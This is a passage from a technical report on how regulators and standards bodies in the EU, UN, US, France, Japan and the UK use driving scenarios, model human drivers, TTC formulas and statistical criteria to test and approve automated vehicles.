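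The most difficult dispute is about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from interpreting sensor data to deciding what to do. Older designs split the work among separate modules, for example one that detects a cyclist and another that plans a path around the cyclist. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan asked the drafting group in October 2026 to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own rules. Japan saw benefits in these systems, which can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. It was concerned that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may not be able to find the cause of an accident.

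When a modular system fails a test, an assessor can examine whether, for example, the camera software missed a cyclist or detected the cyclist but the planner produced a bad path. In an end-to-end system, the failure may not lie in any one component, so it is harder to judge whether a repair fixes the whole class of failures or only the tested case. Poor reproducibility makes a single pass weaker evidence and makes the assessor and the manufacturer more likely to disagree about a result. Testers can still disconnect a camera to simulate a fault, but they can't feed a false signal into the planning module because an end-to-end system doesn't have one.

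Scenario tests also have an advantage here, since they measure what the vehicle does, regardless of how it works inside. But if the manufacturer cannot explain how the software works, it has a weaker argument for extending the results to untested cases. It would have to replace that explanation with many more test runs or with evidence from the road.

Japan suggested that the group first identify the problems, then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need special requirements, and only then consider amendments. It did not propose specific requirements. In a related group later that month, the Netherlands proposed that regulators assess how a company manages its AI, including its training data, model development, validation and changes, and avoid test procedures for particular AI products. The Dutch argued that this would also spare companies from needing a new approval each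 time they update a model. That would help manufacturers, but an audit of the process can't show that the latest version still brakes when a child steps out from behind a van.

The group that will take up end-to-end systems scheduled its first formal meeting for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Its mandate requires rules that are "performance based and technology neutral", so few requirements could apply to end-to-end systems alone.

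## How national agencies and standards bodies use scenarios

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. None of the standards yet covers how an automated driving system (ADS) drives. American work on scenarios has therefore consisted mostly of research and voluntary guidance.

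### Sorting crashes into scenarios

NHTSA's scenario work started from crash records. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 types. These were the crashes reported to American police in 2004 that involved at least one car or other light vehicle. Each type describes what the vehicles were doing just before the crash and the event that made the situation critical, for example "running red light" or "lead vehicle stopped". Carmakers had been using a list of 44 crash types from General Motors, which was hard to update, and the government's own earlier list left out crashes with more than two vehicles.

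The researchers ranked the types by number of crashes, economic cost and functional years lost, which are years of life lost to deaths plus years of normal activity lost to injuries. Three types were dominant. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Type of crash | Crashes in 2004 | Functional years lost | Years lost per 100 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 | 240,000 | 25 |
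| Loss of control without a prior action such as braking or turning | 529,000 | 478,000 | 90 |
| Leaving the road without a prior manoeuvre | 334,000 | 270,000 | 81 |

Running into a stopped car is the most common type of crash, but loss-of-control crashes cause twice as much harm in total. A developer who chose scenarios by frequency alone would therefore spend too much effort on minor collisions.

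The list has two weaknesses as a source of tests. First, its categories are coarse. "Pedestrian crash without prior vehicle maneuver" covers both a child who steps out from behind a parked van and an adult who crosses an empty street in plain view. Second, it describes crashes by human drivers. An ADS is less likely than a tired driver to drift off the road, but it might brake hard for a shadow, which few people do. The crash records from 2004 can't be used to estimate how often that will happen.

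NHTSA has kept the list of pre-crash scenarios up to date. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro et al., 2019) found that nine groups of scenarios accounted for 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes.

### How the 2018 framework assembles a test

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published a method for turning driving situations into tests of an automated driving system. *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) defines each test by four checklists: the manoeuvre, the operational design domain (ODD), the objects and events the vehicle must detect and respond to, and any failure the testers introduce. Its main example is a robotaxi changing lanes at low speed.

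| Checklist | Entry for the example | Details the testers still have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Low-speed lane change | Direction, and what prompts it, such as a left turn ahead |
| ODD | Straight, flat main road; 72 km/h limit; dry daylight | Position of the sun, nearby structures |
| Objects and events | Vehicles ahead, beside and behind in the next lane | Their number, positions, speeds and paths |
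| Failure | None | If there is one, what fails and when |

To add a failure, a tester could unplug the satellite positioning antenna after the car sets off but before it begins to change lanes. The timing matters because a car that loses satellite positioning halfway between two lanes has fewer safe options than one still in its lane.

The same four checklists can produce a series of tests that get gradually harder. The next lane is empty in the first test, and by the last test the vehicles in it are so close together that the robotaxi can't safely merge. The correct behaviour is then to stay in its current lane, so the pass criterion has to change during the series.

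The framework also includes sample procedures, including one for a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop sign out. The car approaches from behind or from the opposite direction at 40, 72 or 105 km/h, starting at least 30, 68 or 105 metres away, respectively. A car already at full speed at those distances would have to brake at about 2.1, 2.9 or 4.1 metres per second squared to stop in time. Any car can brake that hard on a dry road, so the test mainly checks whether the software recognises the bus and applies the rule on stopping for it.

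The oncoming car passes if it stops before its front bumper passes the front bumper of the bus. A car coming from behind would need a different criterion, because it could meet this one after driving along almost the whole length of the bus. The sample lists a divided highway among its road conditions but describes an undivided one in the scenario. In most American states, oncoming drivers do not have to stop for a school bus on the other side of a divided highway, so whether the car should stop can depend on which type of road is meant.

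These draft procedures leave several tolerances as "X", including how far the car's speed may vary before a run no longer counts. Thorn and colleagues also warn that tests of single behaviours may have limited value for judging safety, and suggest running scenarios in sequence. For example, a car that handles merging and school buses well separately may still do badly if it meets a school bus while merging.

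### Federal guidance and rules in preparation

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a public docket for comments on new guidance for ADS developers. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains that the agency last issued such guidance in 2017 and will now release drafts chapter by chapter before combining them. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including one on system capabilities and "behavioral competencies" (what the vehicle must be able to do in traffic, such as merging) and one on verification and validation with advanced testing methods. Others cover safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The guidance will be voluntary, and comments are open until 31 July 2027.

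A binding standard would take longer. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems on 10 March 2026. According to the law firm Sidley, NHTSA will first ask the public how to assess safety performance, and it expects to identify later which competencies need assessment. The agency's head told Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, that officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE will gather data for the requirements, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

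American law requires a vehicle safety standard to have objective requirements and test procedures, and a manufacturer must be able to make sure in advance that its vehicle complies. This is because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and a company can't honestly certify that it will pass a test that depends on an assessor's discretion. A clause like the EU's "sufficient test coverage" would probably be too vague for an American safety standard.

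Until there is a standard, federal officials assess automated vehicles before deployment mainly when a vehicle needs an exemption, for example because it has no steering wheel or brake pedal. NHTSA has granted the robotaxi company Zoox an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The agency's new procedure allows it to permit a small operation first and widen the terms as the technology develops.

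In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme to evaluate and oversee vehicles with an ADS. The agency has since withdrawn the proposal, citing the public comments, its own reassessment and progress on its other ADS initiatives.

### California's permits

States decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads. California approved rules on 28 April 2026 that let companies test and deploy heavy automated lorries for the first time (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

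These distances are too short to demonstrate safety statistically. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used, 50,000 miles without a crash would show with 95% confidence only that the vehicle crashes less than once every 17,000 miles, approximately. Their figure of 1.6 million miles for police-reported crashes implies that human drivers have one such crash about every 530,000 miles. A vehicle that crashed ten times as often would have about a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. The mileage requirement is better understood as a check for frequent, obvious problems.

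The rest of the evidence must come from the safety case. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that applicants must submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles may consult outside experts when reviewing it. As under the UN rules, the company chooses which evidence to present.

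The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, are challenging the rules in a lawsuit they filed against the department in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). Within days, the companies Aurora and Kodiak had the first permits to test automated lorries in the state, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026).

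### France's families of scenarios

France regulates the transport service as well as the vehicle. *Use of scenarios to demonstrate the safety of automated road transport systems* (2023), a methodological paper from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport (DGITM), explains that a 2021 decree defines such a system as the vehicles, the equipment for remote intervention and the rules for operation and maintenance, all for a predefined route or area. The decree also requires dry runs, which makes sense because a shuttle could pass every EU test and still be unsuitable for a particular route, such as one where a hedge hides a cycle path at a junction.

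Since 2022, the ministry has taught a method for generating scenarios by combining road layouts, manoeuvres, weather and other layers of description. DGITM's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) acknowledges that generating scenarios does not prove safety, because it doesn't show that the manufacturer has thought of every reasonably foreseeable situation, that the system has a response to each one, or that the responses are safe enough. In September 2024, officials and engineers met to see whether a finite list could help with the first two problems, and left the third to testing.

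The participants listed scenarios in seven categories. Four cover manoeuvres from the driving test, common accident types, conflicts at junctions, and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists away from junctions. A fifth covers secondary accidents, in which the vehicle reacts to one road user and endangers another.

The last two families are more unusual because they need not involve an imminent collision. One covers caution, such as slowing down beside a row of parked cars or a bus stop, whether or not anyone is in sight. The other covers courtesy, such as letting another driver merge. For these, the ministry is more interested in "fuzzy" traffic rules than in clear ones like stopping at a stop sign. It recommends that engineers start a collision scenario from the two road users and their movements, and a caution scenario from the place. In the example of the child behind the van, starting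 from the place lets the test fail a vehicle that drives past the van too fast even when no child appears.

DGITM proposes to divide the work between the authority and the manufacturer as follows:

1. The manufacturer defines the ODD and the scenarios that its design takes into account.
2. The authority lists families of scenarios that are common in the most common ODDs.
3. The manufacturer explains which families lie entirely outside its ODD.
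4. For each of the others, the manufacturer identifies a "severity envelope", a set of extreme cases chosen so that a safe response to them implies a safe response to all the milder ones.
5. Testers draw concrete scenarios at random from inside the envelope.

The lists have no legal force, and the ministry has not settled which of these steps a third party should check.

The envelope is the most doubtful part of the proposal. With several parameters, there is no single scale of severity. A car that cuts in 15 metres ahead while travelling 10 km/h slower has a time to collision (TTC) of 5.4 seconds. A car that cuts in 45 metres ahead while travelling 30 km/h slower has the same TTC but requires three times as much braking. Software can also handle a severe case better than a mild one. It might brake at once for a child who runs into the road but misjudge a child who steps off the kerb slowly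 and hesitates. The random tests inside the envelope give some protection against this if there are enough of them.

### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's approach has much in common with France's, according to DGITM. In the SAKURA project, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) worked on a catalogue meant to cover all the critical scenarios a system could meet in real traffic. The catalogue separates the possible causes of trouble into the environment, the shape of the road and fixed objects, and the movements of other road users, so testers can vary one cause at a time. If a vehicle fails to react to a cut-in at sunset, they can repeat the cut-in at noon to check whether the low sun was responsible.

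The Japanese project goes further than the French lists in quantifying scenarios. Its database is meant to show how severe a disturbance can be and still count as reasonably foreseeable, and the project compares the automated system with a reference human driver. A Japanese manufacturer could cite these shared figures, whereas a French one has to justify its own limits. Such figures make results easier to compare, but an error in them would affect every manufacturer that relied on them.

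In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it contains no list of scenarios. The British government has supported scenario research at the University of Warwick, which owns a national database called Safety Pool. DGITM notes that British representatives have argued internationally for a shared database.

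The table compares the regimes for which the roles are clearest.

| | Who chooses the scenarios | Who runs them | What success permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The manufacturer, since no federal standard prescribes any | The manufacturer | Nothing directly; the manufacturer may sell a vehicle that it certifies to the general safety standards |
| California | The company, in its safety case | The company, which must also drive the minimum mileage | An application for the next stage of permit |
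| France | The manufacturer; the ministry's lists help to reveal omissions | Mainly the designer of the system, subject to assessment | Part of the case for a service on a predefined route |
| Japan's SAKURA catalogue | The carmakers' joint project | Developers who use the catalogue | Nothing directly; the results can support an application for approval |

### What the ISO standards cover

A manufacturer that sells in all these countries would rather not describe its tests differently in each one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published five voluntary standards on test scenarios:

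- **ISO 34501** defines the vocabulary.
- **ISO 34502** sets out a process for evaluating safety with scenarios.
- **ISO 34503** specifies how to describe an ODD.
- **ISO 34504** sorts scenarios into categories.
- **ISO 34505** explains how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases.

The second standard, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, has a narrower scope than its title suggests. According to the catalogue entry from ASN, Senegal's standards body, the framework applies to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, cybersecurity and the user interface. A robotaxi company therefore can't rely on it for city streets.

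The fifth and newest, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO, June 2025), distinguishes three properties of a scenario. *Criticality* reflects how dangerous the scenario is likely to be, as estimated before anyone has tested the system in it. *Complexity* reflects how many factors can vary, such as the number of other vehicles. *Exposure* reflects how often the scenario occurs in real driving. A single car that cuts in very close on an otherwise empty road is critical but not complex, while dense traffic in the rain on a four-lane motorway is complex even if nobody drives dangerously.

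The standard suggests that engineers could measure criticality by a weighted sum of the expected time to collision (TTC) and the expected speed difference at the moment of collision. Danger rises as TTC falls and the speed difference grows, so the two weights need opposite signs, and whoever sets them must decide how many seconds of TTC are equivalent to one kilometre per hour of speed difference. Two companies could therefore both use the suggested measure but rank the same scenarios differently because they chose different weights.

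Speeds and distances vary continuously, so the probability of a cut-in at exactly 15 metres is zero. ISO therefore expresses exposure as the probability of a set of concrete scenarios, such as all cut-ins between 10 and 20 metres.

To turn a scenario into a test case, engineers add an objective, the steps, the platform, the expected result and a priority. They also remove redundant cases from the set. They monitor whether the test is running as planned, then compare the results with the specification and, for virtual tests, check that the simulation was valid. Finally, they assess how much the completed tests covered. In the contents list, this last step has "recommendations" where almost every other step has "requirements", so the rules are stricter for documenting a test than for deciding how many tests are enough.

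### Making a scenario executable

ISO's vocabulary helps engineers understand each other, but a simulator needs a file. The standards body ASAM maintains a format called OpenSCENARIO for this purpose. A file for the cut-in with a 15-metre gap would contain roughly the following:

1. a reference to a digital road map, usually in ASAM's companion format OpenDRIVE
2. the starting positions and speeds, with the ego vehicle at 50 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h in the next lane
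3. a trigger, which fires when the ego vehicle has closed to 15 metres behind the other car
4. an action, in which the other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane over three seconds
5. a condition that ends the run, such as a collision or a time limit

The file leaves control of the ego vehicle to the software under test. An engineer can also replace the 15 metres with a named parameter and supply a range of values, so that one file describes the logical scenario and the simulator generates the concrete ones. In a newer version of the format, the engineer can write only the constraints, for example that the other car must overtake and then move in, and the tool finds suitable values.

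If the software under test slows down as it approaches the other car, the gap may never shrink to the 15 metres needed to fire the trigger. The run then ends without a cut-in or a collision. A program that only counts collisions would record a pass, even though the planned test did not take place. The comparison of planned and actual test in ISO 34505 can reveal this error.

A common format also makes shared databases practical. Users can search Safety Pool and similar libraries by road type or weather to find scenarios that fit a particular ODD. A small company gets scenarios that would have taken it years to collect, and an authority can look for cases that an applicant has missed. DGITM suggests adding scenarios from vehicles in service, so that the industry can learn from one operator's accident.

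Companies have commercial and legal reasons not to share the scenarios that the database needs. A company that discovers a merge its vehicle can't handle, for example, would give its competitors a useful test case by disclosing it. Mandatory incident reporting can overcome some of this reluctance, but only after the vehicle is on the road.

### Rating tests and approval tests

Euro NCAP, a European organisation, uses scenarios to produce the safety ratings it publishes for new cars. Its testers crash cars and check whether the cars' driver assistance systems avoid staged collisions, for instance with a child dummy that moves out from behind parked cars. They convert the results into a rating of up to five stars, which has no legal effect. In 2017 the Fiat Punto received no stars, but Fiat could still sell it because it had type approval.

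A rating test can be more demanding than an approval test. An approval test sets the minimum a car must meet to be sold, so a test that half the industry fails would take half the industry's cars off the market. A rating test helps buyers compare cars that already meet that minimum, so the rating body needs to make it harder once most cars get full marks.

The United States has a similar programme. NHTSA (2026) proposed adding a test of automatic braking in reverse, including for pedestrians, and telling buyers which vehicles pass. Both programmes mainly rate cars with human drivers. A star rating is less useful to robotaxi passengers, who don't choose the vehicle.

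Manufacturers openly design their cars to do well in these ratings, which is largely the ratings' purpose. If a published test rewards braking for children, more cars will brake for children. The danger is that a car might brake only for a child-sized dummy at the speeds in the test protocol.

### Should the list of tests be finite and public?

The main argument for a finite, published list is that it makes results comparable. If every vehicle faces the same 20 cases, an authority can compare results across manufacturers and software versions, and another laboratory can repeat the tests. Companies also know what to prepare for, which matters most to small ones. A list also helps to catch omissions. If an applicant's ODD includes roundabouts but its documents never mention a car going the wrong way round one, an assessor with the French list will notice.

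One objection to a fixed list of test scenarios is that manufacturers will design to it. DGITM also raises a legal objection. EU rules require manufacturers to consider all reasonably foreseeable situations, but if passing a fixed list counted as proof of safety, the regulator would become responsible for having chosen the right scenarios. After a fatal crash in an unlisted situation, the manufacturer could argue that it had not been asked to test for it.

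The ministry resolves this by using the list only to find omissions. The authority can reasonably suspect that a manufacturer has not met its obligation if it has overlooked a listed scenario within its ODD. Considering every scenario on the list proves nothing about situations that are not on it. The ministry also wants the authority's lists to stay at the functional or logical level, so that the manufacturer has to find and justify the extreme values itself.

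Random selection of concrete values makes it harder to tune a vehicle to the test, but DGITM concedes that it can be a greater burden. If a vehicle fails in 5% of a parameter range, ten random tests have a 40% chance of finding at least one failure, and 45 tests have a 90% chance. A track crew can seldom run 45 tests for every scenario, although a simulator can. Random values also make results somewhat less comparable, because one manufacturer may draw easier cases than another.

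Combining fixed and random cases seems better than using either alone. A few fixed cases would allow comparisons, and random cases from published ranges would show whether the vehicle copes with conditions between the fixed ones. This could also suit the United States. A standard might require a vehicle to pass at *any* gap between, say, 15 and 50 metres. This requirement is objective, and the manufacturer would know it in advance without knowing which gap the testers will choose. The manufacturer would still have to certify the whole range, so the lower limit must be one that a competent system can meet.

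## How a scenario test is judged: formulas and model drivers

When another vehicle cuts in, a crash can be easy or impossible to avoid, depending on the gap and the speeds, so testers need a rule for which crashes count as failures. The European Union uses a formula to decide this. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses mathematical models of a human driver, and a crash counts as a failure if the modelled driver would have avoided it.

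### The EU's cut-in limit

The formula gives the shortest time to collision (TTC) at which an automated vehicle must still avoid a vehicle that cuts in. The moment that matters is when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres inside the lane. Suppose that the ego vehicle is faster by v_rel and that the other vehicle keeps its speed. The ego vehicle has to lose the difference before the gap closes, and it uses up the gap in three stages:

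1. For a time ρ, the system has not yet begun to brake, and the gap shrinks by v_rel × ρ.
2. Over a time τ, the braking builds up evenly to its full strength, β. This costs about as much distance as waiting for half of τ and then braking fully at once, which is v_rel × τ/2.
3. Under full braking, the speed difference falls to zero in v_rel/β seconds. Its average over that time is half of v_rel, so the gap shrinks by v_rel²/(2β).

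Adding the three distances and dividing by v_rel gives

**TTC = v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2**

The second stage involves a small simplification. An exact calculation shortens the distance by βτ²/24, which is about 2 centimetres for an ordinary car.

The European Commission assumes that a vehicle with belted passengers can brake at β = 6 metres per second squared, with ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 20 km/h (5.56 metres per second), the limit is 5.56/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.71 seconds. For a shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers, β is 2.4 metres per second squared and τ is 0.12 seconds, so the limit is 5.56/4.8 + 0.1 + 0.06 = 1.32 seconds. The formula reproduces all twelve values in the regulation's table, including these two. The gaps below are calculated from the TTC.

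| Speed difference | Limit, belted passengers | Gap | Limit, standing passengers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 1.3 m | 0.74 s | 2.1 m |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4.0 m | 1.32 s | 7.3 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13.1 m | 2.47 s | 27.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27.3 m | 3.63 s | 60.5 m |

The formula separates the two extremes of the cut-in from the first section. With speeds of 50 and 40 km/h and a gap of 15 metres, the TTC is 5.4 seconds, above the limit of 0.48, so a crash would be a failure. With speeds of 60 and 20 km/h and a gap of 5 metres, the TTC is 0.45 seconds, below the limit of 1.18, so a crash would not count as a failure by this formula.

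The easier braking limit for shuttles with standing passengers applies only when another vehicle cuts in. For pedestrians and cyclists, the formula uses a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared even if passengers are standing, so the shuttle must brake harder for a cyclist than for a car that cuts in.

The system has some warning before it must react in only 0.1 seconds, because the limit applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the cut-in. If a motorcyclist emerges from behind a lorry and is in the lane half a second later, the formula does not apply.

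However, the requirement holds "independently of environmental conditions", and tyres often don't grip snow well enough for a car to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at only 3, it needs 1.18 seconds instead of 0.71 at a speed difference of 20 km/h. It can then comply only by braking before the other car has crossed the line, driving no faster than the traffic beside it, or staying off snowy roads.

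Below the limit, a collision doesn't automatically mean that the system has failed. The system may switch from avoiding the crash to reducing the harm, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer, for example because braking in a straight line is better than swerving. The rule sets no maximum impact speed for these cases.

The rule also gives no number for a driver who cuts in and then brakes, which is a common way to cause a crash. The formula assumes that the other car keeps its speed after it cuts in, and the separate clause on a car ahead that brakes hard doesn't apply just after a cut-in. The European Commission left the formula unchanged in its 2026 amendment, except that automated valet parking no longer uses it.

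### The two model drivers in Regulation 157

Whereas the formula is about what a machine can do, Regulation 157 starts from what a competent and careful human driver could do. In an annex, UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, describes two models of such a driver. Testers simulate a cut-in with the modelled driver at the wheel. If the driver avoids the crash, the scenario is "preventable" and the automated system must avoid the crash too. Both modelled drivers can brake but not steer. UNECE notes that automated systems may well avoid some crashes that a human could not.

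UNECE calls them performance models 1 and 2. "Threshold model" and "fuzzy model" are easier to remember.

In the **threshold model**, the driver responds to a cut-in as follows:

1. The driver ignores the other car as long as its centre stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its own lane, because drivers normally wander that much.
2. Once the car passes this boundary, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
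3. The driver then takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and does so only if the TTC is below 2 seconds.
4. The braking reaches 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared, after a further 0.6 seconds.

In the UN model, the delay before braking is always 1.15 seconds, whether the other car drifts across or swerves. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the other car is 1.8 metres wide and the speed difference is 20 km/h. If the car moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the driver starts braking 0.4 seconds before the EU's cut-in moment and can avoid a crash that would otherwise happen 0.25 seconds after it. If the car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, the driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the cut-in moment and needs a TTC of about 1.0 seconds at that moment to avoid a crash. The EU formula sets the TTC threshold at 0.71 seconds in both cases, so the UN model is stricter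 than the EU formula for slow lane changes and more lenient for fast ones.

The **fuzzy model** describes a driver who looks ahead and brakes in proportion to the danger. It has three steps:

1. *Sideways check.* The driver looks for a slower car ahead that is moving towards the ego vehicle's lane. There is a risk if the car would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle had completely passed it, with a margin of 0.1 seconds.
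2. *Distance check.* The driver judges the gap by two measures, each between 0 and 1. The proactive measure allows for the chance that the other car suddenly brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It is 0 if the ego vehicle could then stop in time with comfortable braking, at 4 metres per second squared, and 1 if even 6 might not be enough. The critical measure assumes that the other car keeps its speed, and rises above 0 when comfortable braking can no longer prevent a crash.
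3. *Reaction.* After 0.75 seconds the driver starts to brake. If only the proactive measure is above 0, the driver multiplies it by 4 to get the deceleration. If the critical measure is above 0, the deceleration is between 4 and 6.

The two drivers respond differently to the mild cut-in at 50 and 40 km/h with a gap of 15 metres. In the threshold model, the driver does nothing at first, because the TTC of 5.4 seconds is well above the 2-second threshold. If neither car changes speed, the driver waits until the gap has shrunk to 5.6 metres. In the fuzzy model, a gap of 15 metres is too short to be safe if the other car brakes, so the proactive measure is 1 and the driver soon brakes at 4 metres per second squared. With a gap of more than about 30 metres, this driver would not brake at all.

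The sideways check is easy to trigger. If each car is 4.5 metres long, the ego vehicle in this example needs 8.6 seconds to pass the other car completely. The sides of the cars are 1.7 metres apart, so a sideways drift of 0.2 metres per second would close that distance in 8.5 seconds, just before the pass is complete. Drivers often drift that fast without meaning to change lanes.

Regulation 157 uses the same two models for cut-outs, in which the car ahead swerves away from an obstacle, and for sudden braking by the car ahead. The threshold model's driver, following 2 seconds behind, can cope with braking of up to 1 g.

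### How the model drivers compare with real ones

The developers of the fuzzy model had tested both models on drone recordings of everyday motorway traffic, but such recordings contain few dangerous moments. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the two models on near-crashes. They used data from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars with cameras and radar for two years. Of the 685 dangerous cut-ins in its database, earlier researchers had reviewed 209 and kept 51, leaving out those in which the driver swerved or was distracted. Olleja and colleagues could reconstruct 38 of these in enough detail to test the models.

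For each of the 38 cut-ins, the researchers worked out from the video how both cars had moved. They then removed the human driver's braking, kept the ego vehicle at the speed it had just before braking, and let each model take over. The other car always followed its original path. Without any braking, 24 of the cut-ins ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
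| Cut-ins in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Typical (median) start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Share that braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model braked later than the human in 27 of its 34 cases. All three of its crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, as one would expect from its fixed delay. The fuzzy model instead tended to brake too early. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and once for a car still two lanes away.

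The selection guaranteed the human drivers' perfect record, because it included only near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues reply that only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so leaving them out can't have changed much. They also think the drivers were, if anything, worse than average. Two thirds were under 35, and the database identified events mainly by hard braking, so it probably missed drivers who saw the danger early and slowed gently. If the drivers were worse than average, a "competent and careful" model should have braked earlier than they did, but the threshold model braked later.

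Three crashes in the 24 cases that needed a reaction is a crash rate of 12.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The difference in timing is much more certain because it appears in most of the cases.

If the modelled driver reacts too slowly, some crashes that ordinary people avoid count as unpreventable, and a system can have them and still pass. If the modelled driver is too cautious, the system has to avoid crashes that no reasonable human would have avoided. The simplest way to do this is to brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts, which endangers the traffic behind. The annex offers the two models as guidance and doesn't rank them, so a manufacturer worried about cut-ins has a reason to prefer the threshold model.

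Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as how soon the other car will cross into the lane. This should make the threshold model react faster to a swerve and stop the fuzzy model from reacting to a slow drift. Work on the regulation has continued on this and other subjects. OICA's *UN R157* (2026), a proposal from the international carmakers' association, covers incident reporting.

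### Rules for single runs and criteria for many

Some engineers doubt that regulators should use model drivers at all. Myers and Saigol (2020) give two reasons in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. First, the regulator would have to write its own driving program and prove that the program drives well, and the results of Olleja and colleagues suggest that this is hard. Second, a system that must match the model in every scenario may end up copying it, even if a different style of driving would be safer overall.

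Myers and Saigol worked on a British scenario database meant for vehicle approval, where thousands of simulated runs had to be graded automatically. They divide the criteria into two types. A *prescriptive* rule must never be broken, so one violation in any run fails the system. A *risk-based* criterion limits how often something bad may happen, so each run only gets a severity score, and testers need many runs to reach a verdict.

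| What the system should do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Never cause a collision | Prescriptive: no crashes as long as everyone else behaves reasonably |
| Allow for unreasonable behaviour by others | Risk-based: a score for the severity of any crash |
| Obey traffic rules | Prescriptive if others behave reasonably, otherwise risk-based |
| Leave safety margins | Risk-based: always a lower score than for a crash |
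| Be considerate to others | Risk-based |

They need the second type because good driving involves compromises. For example, most drivers avoid stopping just after a blind bend, even though anyone who hit them from behind would be at fault. A rule that banned stopping there would be absurd, since there may be a child in the road, but a system that often stops there drives badly.

The EU's cut-in limit is prescriptive, so one crash above the limit is enough to fail the system. A clean run proves little, because a system that randomly misses one cut-in in 1,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 100 runs without a crash.

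For the risk-based criteria, the regulator first decides how often an outcome of a given severity may occur per hour of driving. Testers divide this rate by the number of times the scenario comes up per hour to get the acceptable rate per run. If a regulator accepts one death in 10 million hours from cut-ins, and a typical vehicle meets one cut-in an hour, the acceptable rate is one death in 10 million cut-ins. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million clean runs, according to the zero-event formula from the first section. With the same hourly limit, a scenario that comes up once in 1,000 hours has an acceptable rate of one death in 10,000 runs, which takes about 30,000 clean runs to show. These counts are valid only if the runs within each scenario follow the real distribution of speeds and gaps.

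Testers must also assign the burden of proof by treating the system as either unsafe or safe until the runs show otherwise. Myers and Saigol work through an example with 10 million runs and an acceptable rate of one bad outcome in 10 million. Zero bad outcomes wouldn't prove the system safe, because a system that only just missed the standard would have a 37% chance of the same result. Two bad outcomes wouldn't prove it unsafe either. Myers and Saigol give the probability of that result as 18% for a system exactly at the acceptable rate, but this is the chance of exactly two bad outcomes. The test needs the chance of two or more, which is 26%. Their conclusion still holds, and even three bad outcomes would not be enough to reject the system. Any result from zero to three therefore leaves the question open, and the verdict depends on the regulator's starting assumption.

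### One death in 10 million hours

The EU has its own risk-based criterion for the system as a whole. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars.

By the zero-event formula, a manufacturer that wanted to show this with 95% confidence by driving alone would need

**hours = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million**

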